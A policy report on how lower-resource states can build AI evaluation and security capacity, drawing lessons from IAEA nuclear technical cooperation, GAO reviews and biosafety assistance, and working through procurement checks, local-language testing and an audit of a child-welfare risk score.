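# Building AI evaluation and security capacity in lower-resource states: lessons from nuclear safety and biosafety assistance

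## Technical assistance, its three recurring failures, and the AI case

Technical assistance is the training, expert visits, equipment and advice that one state or international body gives another. Examples include a course for radiation inspectors, a foreign engineer's three-week visit to a reactor, detectors for a border post and help with drafting a law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn it into weapons, calls its assistance "technical cooperation". Richer governments and international bodies have given such help on nuclear and biological hazards for decades. Governments and UN officials now ask for something similar in artificial intelligence (AI), so that poorer states can test AI systems themselves and defend them against attack.

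Technical assistance is meant to build capacity. Aid donors in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed to define capacity broadly as the ability of people, organisations and a whole society to run their own affairs well. DFID's *How to note capacity development*, a guide from Britain's former aid department, reproduces this definition. Capacity is easier to define for a single task. A ministry whose staff have attended a course on inspecting X-ray machines has received training, but it has capacity if its own staff can still do the inspections five years later without outside help. Lower-resource states are those whose governments lack the money, staff or computing power to evaluate AI systems at scale.

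### Safety, security, biosafety and AI evaluation

In the nuclear field, safety and security are separate jobs. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences to protect workers, the public and the environment from harmful radiation. This definition is from *nuclear safety* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, and closely follows the IAEA's wording. Security deals with people who mean harm, and the IAEA definition quoted by the Swiss technical university EPFL covers theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and illegal transfer of nuclear material. A cracked coolant pipe is a safety problem and an unlocked store of radioactive caesium is a security problem, but the same small regulator often has to deal with both.

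Biosafety refers to two different fields, and experts in one are not usually experts in the other. Programmes that share the name may have almost nothing in common. Laboratory biosafety is the practices and equipment (gloves, sealed cabinets, filtered air, waste treatment) that keep dangerous organisms from infecting staff or escaping. GMO biosafety is control over the movement and release of genetically modified organisms, such as a maize variety that a company wants to sell in a new country. A state's national biosafety framework is its policy, law, procedures and information system for GMO biosafety.

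AI safety is a looser term than nuclear safety. The Brookings commentary *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* uses it for risks ranging from catastrophic misuse to bias and labour market disruption. AI security is narrower and means protecting AI systems, their data and the services built on them from attack and misuse.

AI evaluation means testing a model, or a system that already serves the public, to find out what it can do, how it fails and whom it harms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the main methods as red-teaming (testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave), benchmarks (standard sets of problems with a score) and risk assessments for a particular field. It also lists what an evaluator needs before starting: computing power, access to the model, test data, software for running and scoring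 tests, and the money and agreements that keep all of these available. The paper distinguishes between being able to run a test, being free to choose tests and publish the results, and being able to continue doing so for years. This distinction is useful because assistance may supply only the first.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI. The first began as a taskforce that Britain set up in April 2023. The United States announced its own institute that November, and Japan followed early in 2024 (All Tech Is Human, *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*). More than twenty countries endorsed the role of such institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Mohanty and Bharadwaj 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). By that October, Iyer (2024) counted seven jurisdictions with some version of one, all of them rich, in *From Safety to Innovation*.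 Some names have changed since, and the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in 2025.

### From the IAEA to the Global Health Security Agenda

Most of the experience that bears on AI comes from programmes that grew out of six steps.

- 1957: The IAEA came into being in July, under a statute that 81 nations had approved the previous October, as RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, recounts.
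- After 1986: The explosion at Chernobyl, and then the break-up of the Soviet bloc, led Western governments to pay for safety work on Soviet-designed reactors, with a joint G7 programme from 1992.
- 1991: The US Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar law, which funded the securing and dismantling of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the former Soviet Union, work that goes by the name of cooperative threat reduction.
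- 2000: Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, which took effect in 2003 and gives importing states a procedure for judging the risks of living modified organisms before letting them in.
- 2005: Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the revised International Health Regulations, which oblige nearly every state to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks.
- 2014: The United States, some thirty other governments and international bodies including the WHO launched the Global Health Security Agenda to help countries build the abilities that the regulations require.

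The donors' motives varied. After Chernobyl, they were largely protecting themselves, because fallout from Ukraine had reached Sweden and Wales, and a stolen warhead could have ended up anywhere. Under the Cartagena Protocol, any hazard usually comes from a richer country, where a company develops the modified organism. Assistance helps the importing state judge the product. AI looks more like the second case, which affects who has reason to pay for assistance.

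### Dependency, checkbox compliance and brain drain

Donors have long known that the results of assistance tend not to last. OECD's *The Challenge of Capacity Development* (2006) summarised decades of evaluations, described building lasting capacity as one of the hardest parts of development work, and concluded that both donors and partner countries had underestimated how complicated it is. Three failures account for much of the problem.

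A state is dependent when it can do the work only while an outside provider supplies money, staff, equipment or permission. Dependency usually starts with a sensible decision. The provider pays for something that is missing, the receiving ministry leaves it out of its own budget, and after a few years nobody local has the funds or the habit of replacing it. The benefits stop when the programme does, as DFID warned its own country offices. An AI example comes from a 2025 joint test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of the institute running any of the models. They note that this division of work does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

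Checkbox compliance means that laws, plans and scores exist on paper but nobody does the work they describe. Donors and treaty bodies need something they can verify from a desk, and a statute or completed questionnaire is much easier to verify than the quality of an inspection. Officials with little money therefore reasonably produce the documents first, and sometimes never get further. In AI, the Global Index on Responsible AI compared 135 countries and found that strategies and laws were spreading while many governments still lacked the institutions and enforcement tools to apply them, according to the press release in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

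That finding is hard to interpret because a law without an enforcement office may be a sham or may be too new to have one. The index's data cover only November 2023 to September 2025, too short a period to tell the two apart in most countries.

Brain drain occurs when trained staff leave an institution or a country faster than it can replace them. Training raises what people can earn elsewhere without raising civil-service pay, so better training gives them more reason to leave. Specialists also leave when they lack the equipment they need. For example, a radiation inspector might return from a master's degree abroad, find the ministry's detectors broken, and take a better-paid job with a foreign power company.

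These failures reinforce each other. When trained staff leave, the donor sends its own experts to replace them, and the country comes to depend on those experts. A donor that has to show results from an understaffed office will also be tempted to cite the number of laws passed as progress.

### Why the question is live

Demand for AI testing in poorer states has quickly become official policy. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a risk management framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The elements he named include common approaches to testing, and support so that every country can apply them (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) had already proposed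 a continental institute for research, testing and training. National strategies are multiplying fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

Few of these countries can do the testing yet. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, concluded in its first report that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published over ten years of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the Latin American public sector alone.

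The count is a low estimate of ability because it leaves out unpublished work. Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own organisation, carried out three full audits in Latin America, two of which were never published. Adan and colleagues identified twelve documented African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025, though these are mostly tests of models and benchmarks, which Eticas would not count as audits of a system in use. So some people in lower-resource states can evaluate AI, but evaluation that a government or a public can rely on year after year is scarce.

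Opinions differ on why lower-resource states lack the capacity to evaluate AI. The UN panel sees mainly a shortage of expertise, computing power and data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think capacity follows paid demand, and that no major funder of AI in these regions requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They run an auditing organisation and would gain from such a requirement, but readers can check the funders' terms themselves. Adan and colleagues emphasise control over infrastructure and the design of tests. Programme designers have to take a view because the first diagnosis leads to courses and equipment, the second to conditions in loan agreements, and the third to a different division of authority between the partners.

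### Where the comparison holds

Nuclear safety and AI evaluation are most plainly alike in their need for specialist skill. A reactor inspector and an AI evaluator both need years of practice that a manual cannot replace, and both are rare in government. According to the UN panel, even in advanced economies most governments lack the technical staff to follow changes in AI. The IAEA organises its capacity-building for nuclear safety under four headings: education and training, human resource development, knowledge management, and knowledge networks. In 2023, RSIS published a suggestion that AI programmes could start from the same list. All four headings concern people and what they know, which is probably why they seem to transfer so easily. However, the list does not show whether the nuclear work done under those headings had lasting results.

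Risks cross borders in all these fields. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the Bridgetown meeting that a couple of countries may develop the models but the harm can occur anywhere (*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, Global Issues, 2026). The harm may also differ from place to place. Current models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and the UN panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Developers who test in English in California would be unlikely to catch it.

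However, the border argument gives donors a weaker motive to help with AI than it did with nuclear safety after Chernobyl. A government that fears fallout on its own fields has a reason to keep paying, but a finance ministry in Berlin has less reason to pay for preventing fraud in Kiswahili. Cybersecurity is the exception, since attackers can use a badly defended network in one country to reach others. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams (the specialists who contain a cyberattack) in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. There are some two dozen low-income countries, so that is about one team for every four countries.

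AI resources are also concentrated in a few countries, as nuclear power is. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. Only about thirty countries have nuclear power, but hospitals almost everywhere use radioactive sources, so many states without reactors also need a regulator. AI is likewise used in more countries than produce it, and the methods for checking it have not kept up. According to Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), these methods come mainly from advanced economies and omit many of the risks in developing countries.

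### Where it strains

AI changes within months, while a power reactor runs for decades, so an inspector who learned a reactor's systems in 1995 could still use most of that knowledge in 2015. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, which means growth of 11 to 64 times over a two-year assistance project. Tests also go out of date. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026, so a test like this bought at the start of a project would be nearly useless by the end. Skills in sampling, statistics and exact record-keeping stay useful much longer, so there is a case for teaching them first.

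The concentration of the strongest models in a few companies weakens the comparison more than the speed of AI development does. A reactor is on the territory of the state that regulates it, and that state's inspectors can enter it and, at least in law, shut it down. The most capable AI models are on company servers, mostly in the United States or China, and the developers decide who may test them and how. The UN panel notes that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025.

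There are two partial ways around this. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical files that make a model work, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test those models locally. Many of the systems that affect people in lower-resource states are also of a different kind, such as a hospital's risk score or a ministry's benefits algorithm. The state owns or licenses these and could demand access. Governments can still refuse access for political reasons. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that when Amnesty International tried to audit an Indian state's welfare-matching system, the authorities refused.

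An AI model is a file, so there is also no physical material to guard or count. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall published weights. Nuclear security relies on plutonium being a substance that can be weighed. IAEA inspectors weigh, seal and film stocks to confirm that none is missing, using a threshold of eight kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. Biology is a closer comparison to AI, because a few cells from a vial can grow into any quantity, and laboratory biosafety has therefore always depended more on what people do than on what is in the inventory. A government could still count chips and data centres, but a lower-resource state is likely to have few of them.

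The last difference is that software costs almost nothing to copy, which should favour AI, though by less than it first appears. One good set of tests could go to a hundred governments in an afternoon, which was never possible with a radiation laboratory. But running the tests takes computing power or paid access to a model, often priced in dollars, and newer tests, in which an AI agent has to complete real tasks in a simulated environment, cost far more to build than a quiz. If the questions and answers circulate freely, they may also end up in the next model's training data, after which a high score shows only that the model has seen them before. Evaluators increasingly keep their test sets private for that reason, so a lower-resource state may have to ask permission to use them. Tests in the state's own languages are the least likely to be available free. Test sets that native speakers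 help to develop let a country assess how a system performs in those languages, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN Innovation Network's summary of a brief that the UN panel issued in November 2026.

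## What nuclear technical cooperation delivered, and how it was judged

The IAEA has run technical cooperation for more than sixty years, far longer than any comparable effort in AI. In 2024 the programme reached 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed, with resources of €135.4 million, according to Grossi in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. That averages about €900,000 per country. Lesotho's government set aside €10 million to build one radiotherapy centre, according to the IAEA's *Management of Technical Cooperation for Development*, which covers 2023. The agency usually supplies training, advice and some equipment, and the country has to provide the rest.

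Most of the money goes to fields other than safety and security. Health and nutrition received the largest share in 2024, followed by food and agriculture. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that safety and security were among the three largest fields in 2025. In 2023 the third and fourth largest fields received 17 and 14 per cent, so safety and security probably receive about a sixth of the total. Any assessment of the whole programme therefore mostly reflects work on cancer treatment and crops, although projects in every field go through the same steps.

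### From request to closure

A health ministry that wants IAEA help so its own staff can inspect the country's X-ray machines should make a request that fits the country programme framework. The government and the IAEA sign this document to set out where the country wants help. Kazakhstan's framework for 2023 to 2028 covers nuclear power, nuclear and radiation safety, food security and nuclear medicine. About a hundred frameworks were in force at the end of 2018, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2018* (2019).

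The ministry then works with the national liaison officer, who coordinates the country's IAEA projects, on a short proposal called a programme note. For the 2028–2029 cycle, the IAEA set a deadline of 31 May 2026 and advised governments to plan around the sum they received for national projects in the previous cycle. This discourages wish lists but makes it harder for a government to ask for much more than before.

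*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes what happens next. IAEA staff screen the proposals and help governments develop them. A committee of the agency's Board of Governors considers the projects, and the 35-member board gives final approval, normally in the November before a cycle opens. On that schedule, the X-ray project would be approved in November 2027 and start in January 2028, nineteen months after the deadline for the note. Projects lasted three to four years on average at the time of GAO's review, so this one would end around 2031.

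Such a timetable would cause serious problems in AI. At the doubling times the UN panel cites, the software tasks that leading systems can complete would become 7 to 27 times longer between the note and the first day of work. The IAEA does have quicker routes. Its board approved three projects outside the normal cycle in 2007, and after the 2025 Myanmar earthquake the agency used a fast-track procedure to secure critical equipment within 48 hours.

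Approval does not guarantee funding. The main source is the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which each member state should contribute a set percentage of an annual target. The United States' share was 25 per cent in 2007, while many of the poorest states owed less than 1 per cent. The IAEA pools these contributions, so no donor can trace its money to a particular project. If the fund cannot cover an approved project, the project waits for a donor to pay for it directly. In 2023 these direct contributions came to €30.7 million, compared with €91.3 million from the fund. Some recipient governments also share costs. Lesotho, for example, helped to pay for a CT scanner.

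Donors therefore have little say over the common fund but considerable influence over the extra money. The IAEA's rules bar political conditions, and the head of the programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. The board can still refuse a project. In 2006 Iran asked for help with a heavy water reactor at Arak, a type that can produce plutonium for weapons. IAEA staff endorsed the proposal, titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor", but the board rejected it after the United States and others objected. American laboratories screened 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006 and had only the title for 97 per cent of them. An AI programme could meet the same problem, because a course on testing whether a model can help an attacker also teaches something about attacking.

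Once the project starts, two of the ministry's inspectors might spend some months on fellowships at a foreign institute while a visiting expert helps their colleagues write an inspection procedure. The IAEA would buy the radiation meters. Senior staff can make shorter scientific visits, and others can attend regional courses. Purchases and travel often go wrong. The G-77 and China (2026), the bloc of developing countries at the agency, complained that equipment was delayed or denied and that trainees and experts faced visa restrictions.

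The agency closed 150 projects in 2023 and was in the process of closing 600 more at the end of that year. At that pace, the backlog would take four years to clear, though closures may be uneven.

### Outputs, outcomes and impact

The IAEA publishes plenty of figures about this activity, and they have changed little since 2018.

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories supported | 146 | 150 | 151 |
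| Fellowships and scientific visits | 1,816 | 1,873 | 1,783 |
| Participants in training courses | 3,282 | 3,944 | over 3,700 |
| Share of the fund's target that states paid | 91.4% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Implementation rate (roughly, how much of the fund's available budget the agency used) | 85.7% | 85.5% | 86% |

Expert and lecturer assignments moved more, from 3,640 in 2018 to 2,699 in 2023.

All of these measure money or outputs, the things a programme produces, such as courses and delivered machines. Outcomes are what people in the country then do differently. In the X-ray project, an outcome would be that inspectors visit hospitals, find faulty machines and get them repaired. Impact is the resulting change in people's lives, which here would be fewer patients and radiographers receiving a harmful or pointless dose. The provider mostly controls the outputs, but outcomes depend on the ministry,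 which has to pay the inspectors and back them when a hospital director objects. Impact depends on many other things as well.

In AI, the Kiswahili data that Kenya's institute annotated for the 2025 joint test are an output. An outcome would be a Kenyan ministry testing AI systems before buying them and sometimes deciding not to buy.

### What GAO could check

GAO conducted its review from December 2007 to March 2009. It interviewed American officials, staff of the US national laboratories and IAEA managers in Vienna, and analysed the agency's financial records and annual reports for 1997 to 2007. It also chose a sample of projects to assess whether they made nuclear installations safer, but dropped the question because the IAEA gave it no opportunity to interview the officials who oversaw them. The review is therefore good evidence of how the agency ran the programme, but it doesn't show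 whether the projects made anyone safer. Much of it also concerns the risk of helping weapons programmes, which most interested the Senate subcommittee that requested the review.

GAO found that the IAEA was still using twelve performance measures from 2002, including the number of new partnerships with development organisations and the number of states paying their full share. For 2006, the IAEA reported that it had met or exceeded six and missed one. It could not measure another, and it gave no assessment of the remaining four. Even a perfect score would have been very little evidence of how hospitals or reactors were doing. GAO suggested counting additional cancer patients treated or new safety regulations issued. Treating more patients would be a real improvement, but issuing regulations would not, and giving a programme credit for each one would encourage checkbox compliance.

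The IAEA's internal auditor had found a more basic fault in 2007: almost half of the performance measures in the projects it sampled had no baseline (a figure for how things stood at the start), and half had no target. IAEA officials told GAO that reliable baselines were hard to get from member states. That is believable, since a country that needs help inspecting its X-ray machines may well have no list of them. The countries with the most to gain from assistance are likely to have the poorest records for measuring its effects.

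GAO also criticised the programme's finances. In 2007 the fund fell $3.5 million short of its $80 million target because 62 states had not paid in full, including 47 that had paid nothing. Thirteen high-income countries, among them Portugal and Saudi Arabia, received $3.8 million in assistance. These facts are embarrassing, but if every state had paid and every high-income recipient had withdrawn, the programme would have gained only about $7 million on annual spending of $93 million. Payments had also risen from 75 per cent of the target in 2003 to 96 per cent in 2007.

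Spreading the money over eighteen technical fields probably mattered more. US diplomats wanted four or five priorities. IAEA officials agreed in principle but said they had to respond to what each state asked for, and needs differed. A programme that follows requests is more likely to get local commitment but less likely to finish something than one that concentrates its funds. The agency has since moved a little towards concentration, describing its 458 new projects for 2024–2025 as a more streamlined set that reflected an effort to focus on comprehensive projects.

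The most useful finding for anyone designing an AI programme is that the IAEA did not go back two, three or five years after projects closed to check whether countries had become technically and financially self-reliant. Self-reliance was its aim, and it estimated the chances of achieving it when it assessed proposals. But without later checks or a systematic way of tracking former fellows, it could not learn which estimates had been right or what distinguished the projects that lasted.

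### The IAEA's own evidence

The agency has since published far more about its results. Its three-volume review, *Prospects and Achievements of the IAEA Technical Cooperation Programme in the 21st Century* (IAEA, 2024), covers two decades of work through country overviews, case studies and a survey intended to measure impact.

Surveys can measure opinions about impact, but recipients' opinions have some predictable faults. An institute that may request another machine in the next cycle has little reason to call the first one a waste. Institutes that closed and trainees who emigrated are less likely to reply, so the results overrepresent institutes that survived and trainees who stayed. Even a candid respondent cannot know what the ministry would have done without the IAEA. Factual questions, such as whether the machine ran last month and who paid for its last repair, are less prone to these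 problems because respondents can know the answers and visitors can check them.

The IAEA also has its own evaluation office, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, whose 2007 work GAO drew on. The agency reported for 2023 that it had carried out every recommendation the office issued before that year, and that every project design for the 2024–2025 cycle was of good quality. If the designs now include baselines and targets, that is an improvement on 2007. But a quality check that every design passes is not very informative, and a good design is an output that doesn't show whether the project achieved its intended outcomes.

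Member states disagree about how much further this should go. In June 2026 the EU welcomed the IAEA's efforts to use verifiable indicators of results and sustainability. At the same meeting the G-77 and China called the existing guidelines for screening and evaluating projects "sufficient and effective", and repeated that assistance must carry no conditions. The positions are closer than they sound, since a government can accept measurement and reject conditions. But recipients have reason to suspect that poor results could be used to argue for cuts. GAO itself recommended in 2009 that the programme withhold some assistance from states that did not pay their full share.

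Their larger worry was money. The G-77 and China reported that states had paid 99.6 per cent of the fund's target for 2025. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会*, a statement on the same agenda item, gives 96.6 per cent, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. Either way, states paid nearly all of the target, yet total new resources fell in 2025 while demand grew. The target rose by about 9 per cent between 2018 and 2023, less than prices in Europe. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 3* (2026) argued that resources should go mainly to the countries with the greatest development needs, a milder version of GAO's complaint about rich recipients.

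### When success means that nothing happens

Measuring a project's impact means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, but for a cancer clinic, evaluators can roughly estimate it from the period before the clinic opened, when patients had nowhere to go. Safety work is harder to evaluate because its result is often that something, such as an accident, did not happen.

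Suppose that a country without a proper regulator has a serious accident with a lost radioactive source once in fifty years on average, and that a good regulator would halve that rate. The chance of ten years without an accident would be 82 per cent without the regulator and 90 per cent with it. Neither ten years without an accident nor a single accident is therefore more than very little evidence of whether the regulator works.

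Pooling data from many countries makes the effect of good regulators easier to detect. A hundred such countries would have about twenty accidents in ten years without good regulators and ten with them. If regulators made no difference, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be only about one in a hundred. But a better regulator also finds and reports accidents that used to go unnoticed, so the recorded number may rise after a successful project. AI programmes should expect a similar effect on recorded incidents when they help a country set up a register.

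Countries that ask for help also differ from those that do not, so comparing the two is unreliable. A fairer comparison would be between states whose IAEA projects were approved and funded and states whose projects passed the same screening but were still waiting for money. The two groups would not be identical, because donors choose which waiting states to fund, but they would be more alike than states that asked for help and states that did not.

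Radiation protection also has the advantage that researchers have studied for decades how harm rises with dose. If inspections lower the dose that patients get from an X-ray, inspectors can measure the reduction and estimate much of the health benefit from that research. AI evaluation has no equivalent yet. If testers find that a benefits system wrongly rejects 8 per cent of claims and the ministry fixes it, the gain is easy to estimate, but nobody can put a comparable figure on a test for whether a chatbot helps with fraud.

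### What a checkable success looks like

The clearest result in the IAEA's account of 2023 comes from agriculture. With the agency's support, average cassava yields on demonstration plots and participating farms in Ghana and Rwanda rose from around 20 tonnes per hectare to over 70. The result is clear because there was a recorded starting yield, the unit is standard, and a sceptic could check the figure by weighing the next harvest.

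The reported rise in yields cannot all be credited to the programme, because the IAEA gives no figure for neighbouring farms that did not take part. Farmers who join a project may be better than average, and demonstration plots usually get extra care. The IAEA also does not show what happens to yields after the support ends. Still, the claim is specific enough that a sceptic knows which further measurements to ask for, which is rarely true of a claim that a course "strengthened capacity".

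Pest control can be checked in the same way. GAO listed tsetse flies, which spread disease to cattle and people, among the pests the programme had helped to fight. The fly disappeared from Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar, in the 1990s after a campaign that released sterile males, and traps can be set to check that it has stayed away. Unguja was a good place to start because its isolation made it hard for flies to return, but this also makes it a poor guide to the mainland.

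### What an AI programme should record before it starts

AI programmes can avoid the gaps that GAO and the IAEA's own auditor found if they collect the following in the first weeks, before any training has had an effect.

- What the staff can already do without help. One way is to give them an AI system in which the organisers have planted known faults and write down which ones they find. The organisers should keep the system and its answers private, and run it from stored files so that no company can change it, and then set the exercise again years later.
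- How many AI systems the government bought or put into use in the past year, how many of them anyone tested first, and how often a test changed the decision. The last two numbers may both be zero, and a zero on paper is still a baseline.
- What complaints, frauds and failures involving AI are already on file, and how they got there. Without the second part, nobody will be able to tell a rise in harm from a rise in reporting.
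- Who pays for salaries, computing power, access to models and the annotation of data, and on what date the government will take over each of these costs.
- Which similar ministries or countries applied and will have to wait. The same information from them, collected at the same time, is the cheapest comparison group that the programme will ever have.
- Who received training, in which post, with their permission for someone to contact them later.

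The budget should also fund visits two and five years after the programme ends, by people who did not run it. This money has to be set aside at the start because no project will remain by then to pay for the visits.

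## Choosing which AI evaluations a country should be able to run

A programme has to choose which AI evaluations its staff will run before it can record which of the necessary skills they already have. These evaluations range from checking a ministry's fraud detector to testing whether a new model can break into a power grid, and few lower-resource states can afford to learn them all. High public debt already leaves many of these governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, and evaluation competes for the same money.

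Four kinds of work cover most of what governments want from evaluation.

| Work | Decision it informs | What it needs | Where to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a system the state is about to buy | Buy, refuse or demand changes | Basic statistics and knowledge of the service; past local cases with known outcomes; a trial of the product; a laptop | At home, with borrowed methods |
| Testing general models in local languages | Whether a public service can use a model, and in which languages | Native speakers who know the subject; new test questions; a paid account or a model with published weights; modest computing | Shared among countries with a common language |
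| Monitoring systems in use, and incidents | Repair, restrict or switch off | Investigators; logs, complaints and outcomes; a legal right to obtain them; little computing | At home, with shared incident reports |
| Testing the strongest models for dangerous capabilities | Warn, restrict access or prepare defences | Specialists in hacking, biology and AI agents; secret tests; the developer's cooperation; a lot of computing | Through others, or a shared regional institute |

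### Checking a system before buying it

A vendor's performance figures usually come from tests on people elsewhere. To find out whether the product works locally, a ministry can take old cases whose outcomes it knows, remove the names, have the product score them and compare the scores with what happened. The ministry needs someone comfortable with sampling and percentages, and a nurse or caseworker who can explain the harm each kind of mistake does, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

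The number of cases an evaluation needs depends on how common the outcome is. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their organisation's audit of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. The audit used 2,874 records from one hospital. Between 12 and 17 per cent of the patients had died, depending on sex, so the sample contained at least 350 deaths. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the software marked as high-risk, 68 per cent of the men died, compared with 39 per cent of the women. One hospital has few deaths at that age, and the paper gives no margin of error, so the size of the gap between men and women is uncertain.

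If an outcome affects 3 people in 1,000, the same 2,874 records would contain about nine cases, too few to measure how well a system detects them. To estimate the share of cases a system catches to within five percentage points, a ministry needs about 300 cases, or 100,000 records drawn at random. It can avoid most of that work by taking every known case and only a sample of the other records, then correcting for the sampling.

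The best time to ask for all this is before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract can also require access to logs and a new test after each update. allAfrica reported that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Bridgetown summit that the right to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale".

Countries can check AI projects early at low cost. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and GIZ, Germany's development agency, carried out thirteen light assessments of AI projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and published their method for others to use. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, they advised balancing men and women in the training data and anonymising the farmers' records before releasing them. Both steps are easier and less expensive at the start of a project.

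A check before buying an AI system should cover the ministry as well as the product. In Rwanda, the assessors looked at a landslide detection system, whose value depends on how well the state can get warnings to villages. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) likewise advises governments to match their AI plans to their institutions, data and budgets.

### A child-welfare score, worked through

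The most instructive audit in Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper examined a system that a Latin American government uses to identify children who may need protection. Eticas audited the system in 2019 and 2020, when it was already running. An audit before launch could have uncovered most of what Eticas found.

The model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources, including the census, school files and criminal records. Every month, local childhood offices in pilot municipalities get a list of alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores. The developers couldn't train the model on "risk" directly, so they tested five recorded events as stand-ins. They chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model predicted it best.

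The headline result was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. This means that if one child who entered a separation programme and one who did not are picked at random, the model gives the first child the higher score 94 per cent of the time. The figure is not the share of predictions that are correct, and it does not depend on the threshold the ministry sets for alerts.

Separation is rare, at about 3 children in 1,000. At the threshold for alerts the model caught 73 per cent of these children and missed the rest. Galdon Clavell and Magaard stop there, but a caseworker would also want to know how many alerts are correct. Their figures allow an estimate. **What follows is a derivation, not a finding of the audit, and it assumes that the same rates hold for all 3.9 million children and that exactly 5 per cent get an alert.**

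- Children who enter a separation programme: 0.003 × 3,900,000 = 11,700.
- Those among them who get an alert: 0.73 × 11,700 ≈ 8,540.
- All children who get an alert: 0.05 × 3,900,000 = 195,000.
- Share of alerts that are true cases: 8,540 ÷ 195,000 ≈ 4.4 per cent, or roughly 1 in 23.

About 186,500 flagged children would never enter a programme, and about 3,200 would enter one without an alert. The real numbers are smaller because only pilot municipalities get the lists. If "about 3 in 1,000" means anything from 2.5 to 3.5 in 1,000, the ratio ranges from 1 in 27 to 1 in 20.

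A ratio of 1 in 23 can be acceptable, since a flagged child is still nearly fifteen times as likely as the average child to be a true case. If an alert leads to a visit and an offer of help, 22 extra visits for each true case may be reasonable, but 22 extra investigations that could break up families are not. The ministry has to decide which of these an alert will lead to, and the 0.94 figure is no use for that decision. Simple accuracy wouldn't help either, since a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99.7 per cent of the children.

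"True case" also means only that the state separated the child. Some of the other 22 may be suffering abuse that no agency recorded, and some separations may have been mistakes. Scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and Eticas concluded that the model worked in practice as a detector of poverty. That pattern alone does not prove bias, because poor children may really be separated more often, but a model trained on past separation decisions will repeat them whether or not they were fair. Indigenous children received higher scores although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model.

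The audit's plainest finding was that the developers had trained and tested the model without children aged 16 and 17 or children whose parental information was missing, yet the system still scored them. An official with no technical training could have caught this by asking the vendor which children were missing from the data.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Outsiders have only the auditors' anonymised summary, so they cannot check these figures or find out whether the ministry changed anything.

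### Testing general models in local languages

People can start using a general model on their phones without their government buying anything. Tests in local languages help a health ministry decide whether to use such a model to answer a helpline, which languages it should cover, and which questions should go to a nurse instead.

A model's performance in English is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers are scarce online, so models have less text in them to learn from. Safeguards are also weaker in such languages, so a test in Hausa, for example, has to check separately whether the model's answers are right and whether it refuses the same requests it refuses in English.

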